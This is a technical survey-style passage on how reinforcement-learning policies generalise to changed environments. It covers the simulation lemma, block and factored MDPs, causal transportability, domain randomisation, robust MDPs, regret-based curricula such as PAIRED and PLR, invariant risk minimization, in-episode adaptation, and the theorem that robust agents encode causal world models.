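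Whether a change is small depends on how long the policy has to cope with it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards up to about 100 steps ahead matter. If the policy has a 1% risk of failing at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without failing is 37%. It would fail in only about 1 out of 100 runs of that length if the risk were 0.01% per step.

The lemma compares one policy's returns in two environments, but an engineer may care more about its regret in the new one. Lobel and Parr show that this regret is at most twice their bound if the policy was optimal in the old environment. The bound doubles because the change may lower the policy's own return and also raise the return of some other policy. With the numbers above, the limit on regret is about 1.7 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

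To affect a policy's return, a change must also affect states that the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case e with an average over those states. A collapsed bridge completely changes a town's dynamics at one spot, but it doesn't affect a robot that never crosses it. The dynamics also don't have to vary smoothly with the context. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) proves this with a three-state environment and a policy that always takes the first of two actions. The second action's effects could vary widely between contexts without changing that policy's return. Small changes are therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

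### Why similarity may not be enough to learn from

The simulation lemma applies to a policy we already have. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that finding a policy that works across a family of similar environments can be much harder. They considered episodes of H steps with a total reward of at most 1, and assumed that the environments are very similar. All the environments share the same states and actions. For each state and action, the rewards and transition probabilities differ only slightly between environments. A single policy also achieves nearly the best possible return from the starting state in every environment. They call this combination of conditions Weak Proximity.

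If the differences at each step are far smaller than 1/H, the learner can solve any one environment and, by the simulation lemma, the same policy will work in the others. But once the differences are of the order of 1/H, the number of queries a learner needs can grow exponentially with H, even if each environment is easy to solve on its own and the learner can inspect any state without first reaching it.

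The proof uses a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step, so after H/2 levels there are about 2^(H/2) branches. One branch contains a hidden path that earns the full reward of 1 in every environment. Each of the other branches also contains a path that earns 1, but its position differs from one environment to the next. A learner that trains in a single environment can choose any branch, find the first small reward and follow the rewards to the end. The path it finds will almost certainly work only in that environment, and its average return across the family will be at most 2/H. To find the shared path, the learner has to search through the branches. With H = 100, there are 2⁴⁹ branches (about 560 trillion), and a wrong path has an average return of at most 0.02.

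However, the shared policy works only along its own path. After one wrong turn into another branch, full reward is still available in each environment, but no single policy can collect it in all of them. A learner that estimates the most reward it could still earn from each branch gets 1 for every branch.

Strong Proximity rules this out by requiring one policy that is nearly optimal from every state in every environment. Under this condition, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples many environments and tries every action in each. It scores each action by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return still available afterwards, then keeps the action with the highest average score. For H = 100, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 9 million sampled environments per step.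 This number is large, but it grows only slightly faster than H² rather than exponentially.

This guarantee does not depend on the size of the differences in reward, so the rewards may differ greatly as long as the same choices remain good, including in states off the best route. However, this positive result applies only if the environments share the same deterministic transitions, which Malik and colleagues call a toy setting. They suspect that the exact condition for efficient learning lies somewhere between the conditions in the positive and negative results. The negative result shows that similarity alone cannot guarantee efficient learning, but it is a worst case, and a family of real streets may be much easier than the tree.

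### Changes confined to irrelevant features

Some changes to an environment, however large, don't affect what the policy should do. A block MDP describes a family of environments that have the same hidden states, transition probabilities and rewards, and differ only in how the states produce observations. Every observation must also identify its hidden state uniquely. Zhang and colleagues take the idea from *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019), which studied agents that receive images or text generated by a small number of hidden states. Their example is a robot washing dishes in a kitchen with new wallpaper, which the robot can ignore because its task depends on the positions of the dishes and the dirt on them.

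Let φ be the function that maps an observation x to the hidden state that produced it. If a policy chooses its actions from φ(x) alone, it behaves identically in every environment of the family. If the starting states also have the same distribution, its generalisation gap is zero, even when the environments look very different.

The learner still has to find φ. With only one training kitchen, it may be unable to distinguish features that always matter from features that happen to accompany them there. Zhang and colleagues' approach therefore requires several training environments in which the irrelevant features vary, and methods that look for what stays constant across them. Even then, images from a new kitchen could be unlike anything φ was trained on. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem becomes arbitrarily difficult if the environments' observations have nothing in common.

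In a small experiment with three variables, keeping an irrelevant feature increased a predictor's error in new environments. The third variable was a noisy copy of the second variable's previous value and had no effect on the other two. One linear predictor learned from all three variables and another from only the first two, both using data from three environments. The third variable was then set to arbitrary values in new environments. The two-variable predictor had no generalisation error, but the three-variable predictor had given the third variable some weight, so its error grew without limit as the values became more extreme.

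A feature can be relevant without affecting the immediate reward. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. To predict the return, an agent also needs their velocities, because these determine the next position and angle. Keeping only the causes of the immediate reward would discard information the policy needs, so Zhang and colleagues also keep the causes of those causes.

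A change of wallpaper or lighting fits a block MDP well. A heavier carrot that looks the same does not fit, because the same command now has a different effect. Fog does not fit either if it is so thick that two different states produce the same image.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A new environment may also consist of parts the agent already knows. Kirk and colleagues use stacking blocks as an example. An agent that has mastered the basic moves might arrange the blocks in a new configuration, build a taller stack than it did in training, or use blocks of a new colour.

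A factored MDP provides the structure that makes this possible. Its state is a list of variables s₁, …, sₖ, and the next value of each depends on only a few of the current ones, called its parents:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | parents of s₁, a) × … × P(s′ₖ | parents of sₖ, a).

With ten variables of ten values each, there are 10 billion possible states. If each variable has two parents, its rule covers 100 combinations of values per action, and all ten rules together cover 1,000. An agent that has learned those rules can predict what happens in billions of states it has never visited. The error in predicting the whole state is at most the sum of the errors in the rules, so if each of the ten rules is wrong by at most 0.001 in total variation, the whole prediction is wrong by at most 0.01, the value of e in the worked example above.

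Training still has to cover combinations of variables that interact, such as the robot's load and the paving, but it doesn't have to repeat those combinations for every colour of front door.

A factored environment also does not guarantee that the policy will recombine what it has learned. An agent with perfect rules can predict what will happen, but the best action in a new combination of variables may depend on all of them together, so the agent may have to make a new plan. A network that maps images directly to actions has no rules to plan with unless training happened to produce them.

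### Knowing which mechanism changed

Finally, an engineer may know which part of the environment changed, even if the change is large and relevant. Suppose a hospital has two treatments. A cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones, and B cures 60% of both. In the first city 75% of patients are young, and in the second only 25% are. The table gives the percentage cured under three policies. In its last column, A's cure rate for young patients has also dropped to 50%.

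| Policy | 75% young | 25% young | 25% young, weaker A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 70 | 50 | 42.5 |
| B for everyone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A for the young, B for the old | 75 | 65 | 57.5 |

"A for everyone" beats "B for everyone" by 10 points in the first city and loses by 10 points in the second, although each treatment works the same in both cities. "A for the young, B for the old" is the best policy for any mix of ages, including those of both cities, because it gives each group the better treatment. It stops being the best when A's effect on the young falls below 60%. We could not have learned this from any number of past successes in cities with different age distributions, because A's effect was the same in all of them.

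*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) presents a general theory of transportability, meaning when the result of an experiment carries over to another population. The analyst starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, for example from age and treatment to recovery. The analyst then adds a square, called a selection node, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If a variable has no square, the analyst assumes that its mechanism is the same in both.

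When only the age distribution differs, there is a square at age and none at recovery. The effect of a treatment within each age group then carries over, and the overall effect in the new city is

P*(cured | do(A)) = Σ P(cured | do(A), age) × P*(age),

where P refers to the first city, P* to the second, and the sum runs over the age groups. The first factor comes from a trial in the first city. The second needs only a count of patients in the new one. For treatment A the result is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5, the 50% in the table, and the hospital gets it without giving anybody treatment A. If A's effect may have changed as well, there is a square at recovery, and the old trial can no longer supply the first factor.

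For more complicated diagrams, the analyst tries to rewrite the wanted effect using the rules of causal calculus. This succeeds if experiments in the old population or observations of the new one can supply every remaining term. If every variable has a square, the old experiments are of no use. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether such a rewriting exists for any given diagram.

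The data alone cannot establish which mechanisms differ between two populations, and therefore where the squares belong. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a trial that records patients' language skills but not their ages. Skill varies with age but has no effect on recovery. Suppose language skills are distributed differently in a new city. If people there learn the language at an earlier age, the average effect of the treatment carries over unchanged. If the city's residents are older, the effect may change. Both explanations can fit the recorded data equally well but lead to different predictions.

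A policy can rely on such a stand-in without its designers noticing. Suppose the hospital's software gives treatment A to everyone who books online, and in the first city 90% of those patients are young. A then cures 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of them, well above the 60% for B. In the second city, everyone books online and 25% of patients are young, so A cures only 50%. The software would have worked in both cities if it had used age. Unless the policy is explained, the hospital doesn't know whether it uses age or booking method, and can't tell whether a change in booking habits matters.

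Recent work has moved from predicting effects to choosing actions. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that uses data from several old environments and a diagram of this kind to reduce its regret in a new one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) applies the same diagrams to learning from recorded data with hidden common causes. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a treatment example in which a difference in one hidden variable may alter two mechanisms, so an analyst who adds only one square to the diagram can reach the wrong conclusion.

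All of these methods take the diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that identifying which mechanisms differ between two populations requires more knowledge than drawing the diagram for either one. Doctors may be able to provide this knowledge for a trial with a few variables. For a robot that learns from camera images, somebody would first have to establish which variables the images contain, how they influence one another, and which of those influences will differ in the next town.

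## How can training make a policy hold up under change?

Engineers often don't know which mechanisms will differ in a new environment, but they control how the policy is trained. They can choose the training environments, how to measure success across them, which features the policy may rely on, and whether it has a memory. Each choice helps only if the new environment meets some assumption.

### Three objectives, three different policies

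Suppose a robot has to work in a dry town and an icy one. The best possible return is 10 in the dry town and 2 in the icy one, and training could produce any of three policies.

| Policy | Dry town | Icy town | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C | 8.6 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.4 |

Engineers who maximise the average return choose A, which fails completely in the icy town, where there is little to earn. If they maximise the worst-case return, they choose B, which earns 0.5 more than C on ice and 3.6 less on dry ground. If they minimise the largest regret, they choose C, which stays within 1.4 of the best possible return in both towns.

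The average also depends on how often each town occurs. C has the highest average if between about 12% and 42% of episodes take place in the dry town, and B has the highest if fewer than about 12% do. The other two objectives don't require these probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows where the policy will be used. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches the three objectives to older rules for decisions under ignorance: Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret.

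### Training on varied environments

Domain randomisation aims for a high average. Engineers list the simulator settings that might differ from reality, such as friction, lighting and motor delay, and choose a range for each. At the start of an episode the simulator draws a value from every range. The policy then acts, and the training procedure adjusts it to raise its return. Over many episodes, this searches for the policy that maximises

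E[J(π, c)], with the context c drawn from the chosen ranges.

Procedural generation applies the same idea to whole levels, as in CoinRun and Procgen.

In a small experiment, *GzDRL* (2026) compared two policies for balancing an inverted pendulum on a simulated four-rotor drone. One trained with fixed physics. For the other, the simulator changed the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% in either direction every ten episodes. The second policy's return was slightly lower during training (398 against 428), but over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics it averaged 643 against 440. Returns varied widely between episodes. The test also varied the physics in much the same way as the training had, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would handle changes that the engineers did not foresee.

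The choice of what to vary matters too. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained image-and-text model, in simulation and tested them on real robots without further training. Varying camera position and table height helped more than varying background, lighting and table clutter. Varying all five worked best. Changing them at every frame instead of once per episode improved results further, by up to about 13% for backgrounds.

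Domain randomisation assumes that the real environment lies within or close to the chosen ranges. It typically fails because the variants don't cover the real environment, as *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. For example, varying only friction in a simulator doesn't teach a policy to handle a loose wheel. Wider ranges make this failure less likely but force the policy to compromise. Biedenkapp points out that a policy that doesn't know its context has to learn behaviour that works well on average, which is often not the best behaviour in any particular environment. More variation makes learning harder if two contexts call for opposite actions in the same state, as in his example. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to start training with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

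According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), all known bounds on the loss in performance from simulation to reality under domain randomisation require at least a finite set of actions. These bounds therefore don't apply to most robots, which choose from a continuous range.

### More tasks or more data?

More training levels closed the generalisation gap in CoinRun, but each new level also added new experience. An experiment with recorded data can separate the effects of more levels and more experience. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) trained policies for teams of agents entirely from recordings. They used four simulated settings: warehouse robots, foragers who must cooperate to collect food, agents who connect points on a grid without blocking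 one another, and units in a battle game. There were 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks in total, and many of the test tasks were larger than anything in training. In the warehouse, for example, the training tasks had 2 to 8 robots and the test tasks had 16 or 32.

Policies trained on all the tasks in a setting did on average 3.2 times as well on the test tasks as policies trained on one. The ratio was 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the battle game, 2.9 in the grid game and 1.3 in foraging. These ratios partly reflect how badly the single-task policies did. The best multi-task policy in the warehouse scored 62% as high as a system trained directly on the test tasks, and the best in the other settings scored between 80% and 89% as high.

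Each added task brought its own recordings, so the data grew along with the number of tasks. To separate the two, Hidaoui and colleagues kept the warehouse tasks fixed and recorded up to five times as many episodes of each. Scores on the training tasks improved, but scores on the test tasks levelled off. Adding warehouse tasks instead lowered training scores and raised test scores. Test scores rose only marginally when the policies learned only from the last third of the demonstrator's training, when it was most skilled. Larger networks improved both training and test scores. Hidaoui and colleagues ran the data-size comparison only in the warehouse, so the evidence that task variety matters more than the amount of data is weaker for the other three settings.

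How the training data are mixed also matters. Hidaoui and colleagues put an equal share of every task into each training batch, and test performance fell by 37% when they instead drew each batch from a single random task. The choice of learning algorithm had less effect overall. The best of their three methods averaged 0.75 on the test tasks and behaviour cloning averaged 0.72, although cloning was well behind in the warehouse.

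They explain the benefit of variety with a bound that builds on the simulation lemma. Suppose that moving a policy between two tasks a distance d apart changes its return by at most Ld. Let r be the distance from the new task to the closest training task, and suppose the trained policy is within ε of the best possible return on every training task. Then

regret on the new task ≤ ε + 2Lr.

The distance counts twice for the same reason that Lobel and Parr's limit on regret is twice their bound. With ε = 0.1, L = 1 and r = 0.2, the limit is 0.5. Adding a training task at distance 0.05 lowers it to 0.2. More recordings of the old tasks can reduce ε but not r. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about L may fail where tasks differ abruptly. Nobody can compute the true distances in these settings, so the team approximated them with a few obvious properties, such as the numbers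 of robots and shelves.

### Preparing for the worst case

A policy with a high average return can still fail disastrously in rare cases. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) introduced robust MDPs, which aim for a guaranteed return instead of a high average. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of transition probabilities that might be correct, instead of just one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return under the least favourable choice from those sets.

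The method calculates the value V(s) of each state, meaning the discounted return that the policy can secure from there. It starts with a guess for every V(s). For each action it finds the member of U(s, a) that leads to the worst next states, and then it keeps the action that does best under this treatment:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

Repeating this update brings the values closer and closer to the solution. If the true probabilities are in the sets, the resulting policy earns at least V(s) on average.

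The calculation is tractable because it assumes that the worst case can be picked separately for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, is also one reason robust policies are over-cautious. Suppose a robot's direct route has ten streets, and at most one of them is icy at any time. A clear street takes 10 seconds and an icy one takes 30, so the route never takes more than 9 × 10 + 30 = 120 seconds. A rectangular model cannot represent the limit of one icy street, so it allows all ten to be icy at once, for a total of 300 seconds. The robot therefore takes a detour that always needs 200 seconds.

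The objective itself can also cause over-caution, because the worst case counts in full however unlikely it is. In the opening example, B gives up half the return available in the dry town even if the icy town comes up only once in a thousand episodes. If even one environment is impossible, every policy has the same low worst-case return, so the objective scores good and bad policies the same.

For problems too large for this calculation, a second network can search for the worst case. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, summarised in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), one network learns the task while another learns to disturb it. Pinto and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2017, found that the resulting policies coped better than standard ones with changes in mass and friction. They limited the adversary's force, and the result depends on that limit. Dennis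 and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that applied forces to its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's until the two were equal. At full strength the adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward dropped to zero for the rest of training. The policy also did poorly when they later changed the robot's mass and friction.

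### Choosing environments by regret

An impossible environment has no regret, because even the best policy fails there. Dennis and colleagues used this to build PAIRED, a method that trains three networks together. The first, the protagonist, is the policy that the engineers want. The second, the antagonist, learns the same task. The third, the adversary, designs the environments, for example by placing the start, the goal and the walls of a maze. A round of training goes as follows:

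1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The training procedure estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The adversary gets no reward for a maze without a route to the goal, since both players fail, and almost none for a maze that both can solve. If faster solutions receive a higher reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

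Dennis and colleagues also proved that, when success and failure are clearly distinct, minimising the largest regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists. Suppose that successful deliveries earn between 6 and 10 and failures earn between 0 and 1. A policy that fails on a street where success is possible has a regret of at least 6 − 1 = 5 there. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 10 − 6 = 4 on those streets and at most 1 on impossible ones, so its largest regret is smaller. The proof requires the gap between success and failure (here 5) to be larger than the range of rewards within either. A second theorem states that the protagonist minimises the largest regret if training settles into an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist's policy,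 but nothing ensures that training reaches one.

In experiments, PAIRED's advantage grew as the tests got harder. All methods did well in rooms with a few scattered obstacles. In a hand-designed labyrinth, policies trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for worst-case training and none for domain randomisation. In a harder maze, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Randomly placed blocks almost never form long corridors, so policies trained with domain randomisation had rarely had to follow one.

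PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on how well its antagonist performs. If both players fail a maze that a better policy could solve, the estimate is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building more like it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, FARR, which trains a new policy to the optimum in every environment it evaluates. This takes so much training that FARR can evaluate only a few environments.

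Most successors dropped the adversary. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, runs the policy on them, scores each one and stores the high scorers for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both methods need a quick estimate of regret, and two have been common. MaxMC takes the highest return the policy has ever achieved on a level and subtracts the return currently predicted for it. Positive value loss averages how far the policy's returns exceeded the predicted returns.

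### Do the estimates measure regret?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across the policy's success rates from 0% to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not pick out the levels that the policy solved only sometimes. Positive value loss was only weakly related to those levels, and was so noisy that it also gave many mastered levels a high priority. The policies therefore spent much of their training on levels where they had nothing left to learn.

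Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level. The score is 0.25 for a level the policy solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for levels it always or never solves. Their method samples 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels before sampling again.

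Because hand-designed mazes are arbitrary, they also tested the policies on 10,000 random solvable levels. They found the levels on which each policy did worst, then ran it on those again so that bad luck in the first run would not count against it. In the single-robot task, every method performed about equally well on average across all the levels, but the new method was clearly ahead of PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on the worst ones. In a version with several robots, the older methods didn't even beat domain randomisation.

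This result is stronger evidence against the estimates than against regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues gave their procedure the true success rates and only solvable levels, so that 1 − p was close to the actual regret, it performed as well as their own method. But even with exact regret, according to work they cite, training can stall on levels where the policy has high regret that it can't reduce. This would happen in any environment that requires information the policy doesn't receive.

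Newer estimates try to fix this problem. *TRACED* (2025) adds the error of a model that predicts the next state, and proves a tighter limit on the estimate's error if the added term has the right weight. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, instead look for moments when the policy was in a promising position and then did worse than it could have. A network may wrongly rate an impossible level as promising, so they set the score to zero for any level the policy has never solved.

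Mead and colleagues tested this on mazes in which the agent may have to fetch a key to open a door. A random maze usually has another way round, so few of the training levels required the key. The p(1 − p) score and PLR with the two older estimates did poorly on these mazes, while PLR with the new estimate was the best of the existing methods. Their own system, which did better still, brings back the learned adversary but builds the maze piece by piece as the agent explores, which makes it easier to tell which piece caused the difficulty. Its lead grew when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 cells. However, they compared methods after equal numbers of policy updates, and their system takes about four times as long as PLR or ACCEL. They accept that replay may be the better choice for small environments.

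The broadest recent comparison, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), used simulated four-legged robots instead of mazes. It trained five kinds of robot and compared the methods on four sets of levels for each, making 20 comparisons. A simple terrain curriculum was among the top methods in 13 of them, more than any other method, and ACCEL came second. The curriculum relies on whether the robot completed the task and how far it travelled, and uses no estimate of regret.

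Neither PLR nor plain domain randomisation was ever among the top methods. PLR beat plain domain randomisation on two of the five robots (45.9% against 34.9% on one, and 33.5% against 20.9% on the other), but not on the other three. Two versions of domain randomisation that changed only the mix of levels were sometimes among the top methods, without extra computation. A version weighted towards easy levels did well on random levels for three robots, but never on the held-out levels. These results come from one learning algorithm and one training budget, but they suggest that some of the gains credited to regret come from a sensible order of difficulty. A fair test should therefore include a curriculum that needs little computation as well as uniform randomisation.

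### Relying on features that stay reliable

Varied training changes what the policy experiences but lets it use any feature that helps. Invariant learning aims to restrict the policy to features that predict equally well in every environment. On the delivery robot's rainy streets, the shine of water on the ground predicts slippery paving equally well in every town, while umbrellas predict it better in some towns than in others. Invariant learning would therefore aim to keep the shine as a feature and discard the umbrellas.

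Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The engineers collect labelled data from several environments and record which environment each example came from. One part of the network computes features φ, and a final layer w predicts the right answer from them. Let R_e be the error in environment e. Training minimises

Σ R_e(w, φ) + λ Σ ‖∇_w R_e(w, φ)‖²,

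where both sums run over the environments. The second term measures how much each environment "pulls" on the final layer. If the same final layer is best in all of them, every pull is zero. If the network uses umbrellas, a town where umbrellas are a strong sign of slipperiness pulls their weight up and another town pulls it down, so λ makes that feature expensive.

In their best-known test, a network had to classify handwritten digits into two groups. A digit's colour agreed with its label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Because some labels were wrong, a network that relied on shape could be at most 75% accurate. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and classified 17% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 67% for one trained with the invariant method. Zhang and colleagues' three-variable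 experiment, in which a predictor that ignored the irrelevant variable had no generalisation error, supports the same idea for sequential problems.

Both were small problems with one obvious false cue. With more false cues, the method can fail because a combination of them may look stable. Suppose umbrellas and lit shop signs both accompany slippery paving, with link strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 in one training town and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 1.2 in both towns, so the objective does not penalise relying on it. In a third town where both links are 0.1, the sum has a strength of 0.2 and the policy brakes at the wrong times. Another training town would probably have shown that the sum is unstable. In general, a linear model needs more training environments than false cues, and camera images may contain thousands of such cues.

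In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that with too few training environments, a predictor that uses only the false cues can satisfy the invariant risk minimization objective and have a lower training error than the correct one. They also showed that a nonlinear network can satisfy the objective yet behave like an ordinarily trained one once the test data differ enough from the training data, which is when invariance was supposed to help. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared invariant and other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, tuning each with equal care. Ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as any of the specialised methods.

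These tests were of image classification, so they don't rule out a benefit for policies, but they show that the objective alone can't replace knowing which features vary. The engineers must also be right that some useful feature keeps the same link to the correct action when the environment changes. For example, the side traffic comes from fails this condition when a robot moves from Britain to France.

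### Adapting within an episode

All the methods so far can produce a policy that behaves the same way in contexts it cannot tell apart. A policy with memory can do better by inferring its context from everything it has observed and done in the episode. It is still trained to maximise average return, but it can take a compromise action at first and the right one for its context later.

How much memory helps depends on what the first few actions reveal. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make and must cross a canal for each. One of two bridges is closed all day, and each is equally likely to be the closed one. A delivery over the open bridge earns 1, a trip to the closed one earns 0, and a long way round always earns 0.6. A policy without memory does best by always taking the long way, for a return of 6. A policy with memory can try the left bridge first, which earns 0.5 on average, and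 then use whichever bridge is open for the other nine deliveries, for an average total of 9.5.

With only one delivery to make, the robot should not try a bridge, because the average return is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the long way round. Trying a bridge is also a mistake if the wrong one drops the robot into the canal and ends the episode, because the average return is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, less than the 6 from the long way round. And if the robot never finds out whether a parcel arrived, it cannot learn which bridge is right and can do no better than 6. Adaptation therefore needs early experience that is informative and that the policy can observe, with any early losses small enough for later rewards to make up.

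*RMA* (Kumar and colleagues, 2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, trains a four-legged robot to adapt as it walks. Training takes place in simulation and has two stages. In the first, an encoder network compresses the simulator's true settings, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives. In the second, another network learns to estimate this list from about the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. The real robot has no access to the true settings, so it uses the estimate. If a foot slips, the joints move differently from what the commands would normally produce, and the estimate changes within a few steps. The robot walked over sand, pebbles and long vegetation without any further training. On sand, it only needed to identify a combination of settings under which its legs would respond in a similar way, so it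 did not have to recognise the surface as sand.

AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained on a vast collection of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The rules for combining objects were often hidden, so AdA had to explore deliberately. It remembered its several attempts at each task, which let it use an early attempt to find out which objects combine and a later one to apply the answer. On new tasks it improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players, without any change to the network's parameters. Later attempts would not help a robot that must succeed on its first delivery.

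Sometimes a sensor or an operator can supply the context directly. The simplest approach is to add it to the policy's observations, but Biedenkapp notes that this doesn't always help and may require very different training settings. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* uses a second network to generate the weights for part of the policy from the context, so that the context changes how the policy responds to its observations. This generalised better than earlier designs in several environments and was less sensitive to irrelevant context variables than several alternatives. Other researchers estimate only the parts of the context that matter for what the policy is currently doing. According to Biedenkapp, this idea began in small simulations and has recently worked on real robots.

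Adaptation still depends on the training contexts. A policy learns how to interpret a slip from the slippery surfaces in its simulator, and on a surface outside that range it may make a wrong estimate with high confidence. For this reason, RMA and AdA both combined memory with highly varied training. Policies also learn to explore only if exploring increased their reward in training. If every training town had both bridges open, the robot would not be rewarded for remembering which one it tried.

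## Does a policy need a model of why it works?

The training methods described so far adjust a policy until it earns a high return in many environments. None of them requires the policy to represent cause and effect, and the engineers who use them may not understand the causes either. Recent theorems nevertheless show that a policy must encode a model of its environment if it performs well under enough changes or achieves enough different goals. Robots that avoid obstacles without a map, and crafts that people practise without understanding why they work, seem to show the opposite. Much of the disagreement depends on which changes the policy has to handle.

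### What robustness reveals

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a single decision, such as a doctor estimating a patient's risk. The reward depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of them hidden from the agent. The decision does not affect any of these variables. Before the agent decides, somebody may intervene on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or swapping true for false. The intervention may also be probabilistic. The agent knows which intervention applies, and with what probability, but cannot retrain.

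Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent's policy has zero regret under every intervention of this kind, an observer who knows the reward function can use the policy's decisions alone to work out how all the variables that influence the reward depend on one another, including both the causal diagram and the probabilities.

A guessing game shows how this is possible. A hidden variable Y is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the agent earns 1 for guessing it correctly. Now somebody forces Y to 0 with probability q. Y is then 1 with probability 0.7(1 − q), and the best guess is 1 for as long as this is above one half. The two guesses are equally good when

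0.7(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 2/7, or about 0.29.

An observer who does not know the 0.7 can ask for the agent's guess at many values of q and note where the guess changes from 1 to 0. If it changes at q = 2/7, the unknown probability must be 0.5/(1 − 2/7) = 0.7. The agent never stated a probability, but it had to use 0.7 to switch at the right place for every q.

The same method can identify causal links. Suppose the delivery robot on the rainy street has to guess whether the paving is slippery, and somebody either puts umbrellas out or takes them all away. If the observer recovers the same probability of slippery paving in both cases, umbrellas have no effect on the paving. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would instead show a large effect. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the reward and works back through their chain of causes.

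The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent could make the same decision every time. It also has exceptions, but they occur only by exact coincidence. For example, one variable might change only how widely another varies, without changing the average reward of any decision.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also allowed some regret. Suppose the agent's regret in the guessing game can be at most 0.1. If Y is 1 with probability m after the intervention, guessing 1 earns m and guessing 0 earns 1 − m, so the worse guess earns |2m − 1| less than the better one. This stays within the limit when m is between 0.45 and 0.55. The agent may therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.21 and q = 0.36, and an observer who assumes it switches exactly where the two guesses are equally good infers a probability between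 about 0.64 and 0.78. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The method may miss weak causal links entirely. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, it recovered the causal diagram much better than chance, even from agents with fairly high regret.

The converse also holds. Someone with the correct causal model can calculate the best policy for any intervention, and small errors in the model lead to small regret. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each shift as an intervention on a causal model and plans with a joint estimate of the current state and which shift has occurred.

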